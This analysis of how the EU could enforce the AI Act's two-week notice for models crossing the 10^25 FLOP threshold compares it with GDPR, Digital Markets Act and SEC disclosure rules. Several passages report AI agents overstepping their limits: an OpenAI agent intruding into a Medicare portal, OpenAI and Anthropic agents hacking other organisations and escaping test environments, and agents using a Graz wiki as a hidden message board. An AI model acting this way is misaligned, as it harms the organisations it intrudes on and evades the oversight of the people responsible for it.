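The two-week deadline is only slightly longer than the uncertainty about when a model crosses the threshold, which was about 12 days for a run on 16,384 H100 chips. A notice that is a few days late by the AI Office's calculation may therefore be on time by another acceptable method.

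If the deadline runs from the day the developer knew about the threshold crossing, the measurement matters less, but evidence is harder to get. The only records of what the developer knew are budgets, spreadsheets and messages written by its own staff, and a company that expects a dispute can write fewer of them.

One company might forecast its compute every week, save each forecast, and notify nine days late because its lawyers misread the rule. Another might make no forecast until training ends, discuss compute only by phone, and notify three months late. The Commission could prove the first company's violation from its files but would find almost nothing in the second's. If it fines only the first company, others will learn to keep worse records.

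A critic could add that an unenforceable rule may be worse than none, because the AI Office might plan its work as if it knew about every large model when it had heard only from the companies that chose to comply.

### The case for

A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs millions of dollars, so a budget, chip reservation or cloud contract will usually predate it. The Commission can compare the date of that record with the date of the notice, and doesn't need to know the day the run crossed the threshold.

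Failing to monitor compute is also a weaker defence for missing the deadline than it seems. In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute. It can't fine a company merely for ignoring the guidelines, but it can fine one that negligently misses the deadline, and a company that had ignored them would have trouble arguing that it had been careful.

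Most companies also have little to gain from filing a few weeks late. The notice needs only one number and an explanation of the method, and the heavier safety duties begin when the model crosses the threshold, whether or not the company has filed. Only companies that want to avoid the safety duties altogether have a real motive to hide the crossing, and they would probably not file at all. A missing notice is easier to prove than a late one, because the Commission only has to show that the model crossed the threshold and that no notice arrived.

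How far these arguments go depends on how the crossing came about.

### A planned run

The company with 20,000 chips approved a plan for 2 × 10^25 FLOP on 8 February and notified on 18 June. If the deadline runs from the approval, the notice was due on 22 February and came 116 days late. The company might say that its managers weren't sure of the plan until the chips started running on 1 March. The deadline would then be 15 March, and the notice would still be 95 days late. The 30 per cent margin doesn't help either, because if the forecast was 30 per cent too high, the real total would be 1.4 × 10^25, still above the threshold.

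The start of training is therefore a useful fallback date for the Commission. A company that has begun a training run can hardly claim it didn't know the run's approximate size. If the planned compute was well above the threshold, a notice that arrives more than two weeks after the start is late on any plausible account of what the company knew.

If this company had filed between 22 February and 15 March, it would probably have broken the rule, but the AI Office might not have been able to prove it. Those three weeks matter little in practice, because even a notice on 15 March would have reached the AI Office 11 weeks before training ended.

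The fallback works less well for short runs on very large clusters. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in about six days, so the model would already be trained two weeks after the start. To enforce early notice of such a run, the AI Office would have to prove when the company made its plan.

### An unplanned crossing in post-training

The evidence is much weaker near the threshold. In an earlier example, a company approved a second round of reinforcement learning that raised its forecast total to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Suppose the company notifies the Commission on 3 November.

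| If the two weeks began with | Notice due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The approval on 10 September | 24 September | 40 days late |
| The crossing on 8 October | 22 October | 12 days late |
| The engineer's count on 30 October | 13 November | 10 days early |

The engineer's count doesn't start a new period, but the date of 8 October is uncertain because this stage of training was slow. With a counting method that gave totals 10 per cent lower, the model would have finished at about 9.6 × 10^24 and never crossed the threshold.

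The Commission's best approach would be to hold the company to its own method. If the managers approved the second round on a forecast of 1.07 × 10^25, the company shouldn't be allowed to switch in November to a calculation that gives 9.6 × 10^24. This works only if there is still a record of the forecast. A company that had used the method with the lower result from the beginning, and could give a technical reason for it, would probably avoid a fine.

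This gap in the rule affects the models that matter least, those just above the threshold. A model trained with 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, for which no notice is required.

### An ability discovered after release

Suppose a future law required companies to report a model within two weeks of it becoming able to solve half of a set of hacking tasks. The model in an earlier example reached that level in September, three months after its release, with the help of an outside developer's software. The company might not find out until it next runs the test in November.

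The company had not predicted this crossing in any budget, and no decision by its staff caused it. A regulator could prove when the software came out and when the company ran its test, but would have great difficulty proving on which day in between a careful company would have known about the crossing.

A general duty to monitor would be too vague to enforce, so the law would need to set a schedule, such as a test every eight weeks with the best publicly available tools. The regulator could then check whether the company ran each test on time and reported any pass within two weeks. That deadline would be enforceable, but the model might have had the ability for up to eight weeks before the test that detected it, or longer if earlier tests missed it.

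An incident in 2026 shows how long discovery can take, though it did not involve a model crossing a threshold. That June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The intrusion was discovered in August, and a report followed on 10 September. A two-week deadline counted from the intrusion would have passed by 14 July, before the discovery. A deadline counted from the discovery would have passed between 15 August and 14 September, depending on the day in August.

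### The Commission's tools

The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). These powers come from four articles of the AI Act, some of which are much more useful than others for dealing with a late notice.

| Article | Power | Use against a late notice |
|---|---|---|
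| 91 | Request documents and information | Can produce the budgets and forecasts that show what the company knew |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | Can help to show that the model is above the threshold, but hardly when it crossed |
| 93 | Require corrective measures | Little, once the notice has arrived |
| 101 | Impose fines | The main penalty |

An information request under Article 91 must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The Mondaq article describes these requests as a way to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55, but Article 91 covers compliance with the whole Act. The AI Office could therefore ask for the forecast behind an Article 52 notice and the date an employee first made it.

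Under *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Asked such a question, the company with 20,000 chips would have to hand over the plan of 8 February, refuse, or lie. If it lied and a whistleblower later produced the plan, the Commission could fine it for the false answer without first establishing exactly when the two weeks began.

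The Commission's implementing regulation setting detailed rules for Article 92 evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. According to the law firm CMS, the draft regulation would have let the Commission require access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. With the weights, the Commission could count a model's parameters and catch a provider that had understated the model's size, but it couldn't tell on which day the training compute passed 10^25 floating-point operations.

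Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission normally holds a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Withdrawing a model because its notice came three weeks late would be far out of proportion to the breach. A binding commitment to send the AI Office a dated compute forecast every month, for example, could be more useful. In the 2024 text, the part of Article 93 on correcting breaches refers to Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 52. If the provider never sends a notice, the Commission can itself classify the model as one with systemic risk.

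The remaining option is a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage sets the limit for any company with more than €500 million in turnover, so a company with €10 billion could in theory pay €300 million. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so the Commission still needs at least a rough idea of how late the notice was.

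The implementing regulation also sets limitation periods for imposing and collecting fines. The European Commission says these periods are needed for legal certainty, but they also mean that a breach could go unfined if it stays hidden long enough.

### Honest mistakes and the need for fault

The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 only if the breach was intentional or negligent. This matters most for companies close to the threshold. Suppose a model's true total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and its provider sent no notice. All of the providers below missed the deadline, but they would be in very different positions:

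| What the provider did | Likely finding |
|---|---|
| Estimated 9 × 10^24 by an acceptable method and kept monitoring | No fault |
| Estimated 9 × 10^24, knowing that its method gave results about 20 per cent too low | At least negligence |
| Made no estimate | Negligence |
| Forecast 1.2 × 10^25 and told nobody | Intent |

The honest provider's estimate was off by 22 per cent of the figure it reported, within the 30 per cent error that the Commission accepts. The Commission could hardly call the provider negligent for using a method that meets the accuracy standard in its own guidelines.

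But the margin doesn't change the threshold, so the provider still failed to give a notice that was due. The Commission could designate its model and backdate the safety duties to when it crossed the threshold, since the guidelines don't make designation depend on fault. A fine for not meeting those duties in the meantime would again require intent or negligence, and a provider that honestly believed it was below the threshold would have a good defence.

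The defence of honest error works only for models whose true total lies between 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, at least where the provider has finished counting. Above that range, any estimate within the permitted error exceeds 10^25 and should have led to a notice. Forecasts can also be wrong because plans change, but then the provider should realise this during training.

The defence also ends when the provider learns of its mistake. Suppose a recount on 1 July shows that the model crossed the threshold on 20 May. The two weeks ended on 3 June, so the provider can no longer file on time. If it files on 2 July, the Commission would have to show that a careful company would have done the recount earlier. If it waits until August, it has no good excuse for the extra month.

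In *Deutsche Wohnen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice held that a company can be at fault under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, without realising that its conduct was unlawful. A regulator can fine the company if it could not have been unaware that the conduct was unlawful. If the Court reads Article 101 in the same way, a provider planning to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP could not avoid a fine by saying it didn't know about the two-week rule.

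### What the AI Office has done so far

As of early December 2026, no public case had concerned a late or missing notice under Article 52. But the AI Office may well have dealt with late notices without announcing them, because it prefers to settle problems in private, through what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice".

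Its first formal requests for information went out in late August, but sources differ on the date. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests, and 29 August was a Saturday.

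The requests covered two subjects:

- Safety and security. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by other AI systems, what access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) gives these details, based on reporting by Euractiv.
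- Copyright and transparency. According to Mondaq, these requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in the informal dialogues.

None of the published accounts mentions a question about when a provider first expected to cross the compute threshold. Mätzler comes closest, writing that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk. A company that hadn't checked might discover, while answering, that it should have notified months earlier.

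The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider of general-purpose models would be unwise to assume from the title that it could ignore them. According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request for some AI systems. Article 101, however, makes no such exception for providers of general-purpose models.

The most prominent investigation so far concerns incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked other organisations. The AI Office began it in October, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Each company received two requests, and the Commission had their replies by 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* on the French technology site KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected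 formal proceedings that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests. The central issue is whether the companies properly assessed the risks of their internal research.

OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report after its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Providers of systemic-risk models have to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it on 5 September. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report, but its spokesperson would not say when, according to Cornelißen. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether the report was late, and they would have the same problem with a threshold notice.

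The October investigation could still affect the two-week rule, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models that are still in testing. A Commission official said that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* on the Italian site Punto Informatico. That is hard to reconcile with a notice due before training has begun. A provider accused of notifying late could cite the official and argue that it had no duty to the Commission until it had a finished model to sell. The Commission would presumably reply that the official was talking about safety duties, and that Article 52 expressly covers a threshold the model *will* meet. If the incident cases reach court, how the judges treat unreleased models could settle much of this argument.

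Staffing will limit how many late notices the AI Office can pursue. The figures are easy to confuse because they count different groups. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. An earlier count, in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, covered everyone working on AI safety. The advocacy group Pour Demain considers the planned numbers inadequate and recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

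Epoch AI had already listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, roughly one for each member of a 36-person unit. An office of that size will surely investigate models that escape from their test environments before it looks into a notice that came nine days late. It could pursue a few serious cases, such as a large model that a company never reported, and rely on those cases to influence other companies.

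In November, Pour Demain and others wrote an open letter to EU leaders (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute because, they argue, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

### Data breaches and the 72-hour rule

The GDPR shows that a regulator can enforce a much shorter deadline that starts when an organisation learns of an incident. An organisation must report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. European data-protection authorities treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data.

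Ireland's Data Protection Commission had to decide when Twitter should have known about a data breach. A fault in Twitter's Android app had made some users' protected posts public, and a contractor passed a report of it to Twitter's American parent company on 29 December 2018. The parent's lawyers decided on 3 January that the company should treat this as an incident. Staff then missed a step in the internal procedure, so the data-protection officer for the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible, heard of it only on 7 January. The subsidiary notified the regulator the next day.

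Twitter argued that the 72 hours began on 7 January. In December 2020, the regulator decided that Twitter's Irish company should have been aware of the breach by 3 January at the latest, which made its notice two days late. The regulator fined the company €450,000 for the delay and for documenting the breach poorly.

This reasoning would apply well to compute thresholds. Suppose an engineer forecasts on 3 May that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, but the legal team doesn't hear about it until 24 May. Under the Irish regulator's approach, the company could not count the two weeks from 24 May, because a properly organised company would have passed the forecast on sooner.

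The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a data breach 22 days late. Criminals had tricked hotel staff in the United Arab Emirates into giving up their login details, then used them to obtain the data of more than 4,000 customers. Booking.com learned of the breach on 13 January 2019 and should have reported it by 16 January, but didn't do so until 7 February.

In both cases the regulator had a dated message from outside the company. A contractor had reported the fault to Twitter, and a hotel had contacted Booking.com. Outsiders won't normally write to a developer to say that its model is about to cross 10^25 FLOP. The closest equivalent is the contract with a cloud company, which a developer with its own data centre doesn't have.

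The GDPR also requires an organisation that reports after 72 hours to give reasons for the delay, and it requires organisations to document every breach so that the regulator can check whether they complied. Article 52 of the AI Act includes neither duty, so a provider can send a late notice without mentioning that it is late. Adding both duties to the Act would make the two-week rule much easier to enforce and would add little burden for honest providers.

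### Counting users and shares

The law most similar to the two-week rule is probably the EU's Digital Markets Act. It presumes that a large enough company is a "gatekeeper", with special duties towards competitors and users. Among other tests, one of the company's main services must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds, and it can submit arguments against the presumption. If it intentionally or negligently fails to notify the Commission, it can be fined up to 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

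It is easier to tell when the deadline starts because the thresholds use figures for whole financial years, so a company doesn't have to find the day on which it gained its 45-millionth user. Booking, for instance, notified on 1 March 2024, two months after its 2023 financial year ended. Seven companies filed when the first notices were due in July 2023. The Commission could easily have named all seven in advance, which it can't do for every developer near 10^25 FLOP.

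American securities law has an even stricter rule. An investor who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose it. In February 2024 the deadline fell from ten days to five business days for investors who may seek to influence the company. American courts have held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't need to prove intent, so an investor who files late has broken the law even if the delay was unintentional.

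In September 2024 the SEC announced settlements with 23 companies and individuals over late reports of large shareholdings and insiders' trades. Individuals paid between $10,000 and $200,000, and companies between $40,000 and $750,000. In January 2025 the SEC also sued Elon Musk, alleging that his purchases of Twitter shares took his stake past 5 per cent on 14 March 2022 and that he disclosed this on 4 April, 11 days after the 24 March deadline.

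| Rule | Window | Example | Delay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 72 hours | Twitter | 2 days | €450,000 |
| GDPR | 72 hours | Booking.com | 22 days | €475,000 |
| Digital Markets Act | Two months | Booking's 2024 notice | None | None |
| US shareholding rule | Ten days, now five business days | Settlements of September 2024 | Varied | $10,000 to $750,000 |

The SEC could allege a delay of exactly 11 days because brokers record every purchase of shares and the listed company publishes how many shares exist, so anyone with the records will calculate the same percentage. For compute, two careful engineers can disagree by 11 days about when the same run crossed the threshold, and only the developer has detailed records. Copying the American rule, which punishes late notices regardless of fault, would be unfair because it would penalize some developers for honest estimates.

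A narrower version could work, in which the EU charges a modest daily penalty, without having to prove fault, when a company starts a run planned for more than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and doesn't report it within two weeks of starting. Honest errors in estimating compute would rarely matter above that level, and the start of training is easier to prove than the date of a forecast. New York's law on AI developers already sets a fixed penalty of $1,000 a day for companies that fail to register. An EU penalty would have to be higher to influence a company that spends millions of dollars on a single run.

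Even users are harder to count than shares. The retailer Zalando challenged its classification as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, arguing that only visitors who had seen products from outside sellers should count towards the 45 million-user threshold. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025, letting the Commission count all of Zalando's more than 83 million users because the company couldn't separate those visitors from the rest. The Commission could try the same argument against a provider that leaves evaluations and failed experiments out of its compute total but can't show which chips did that work.
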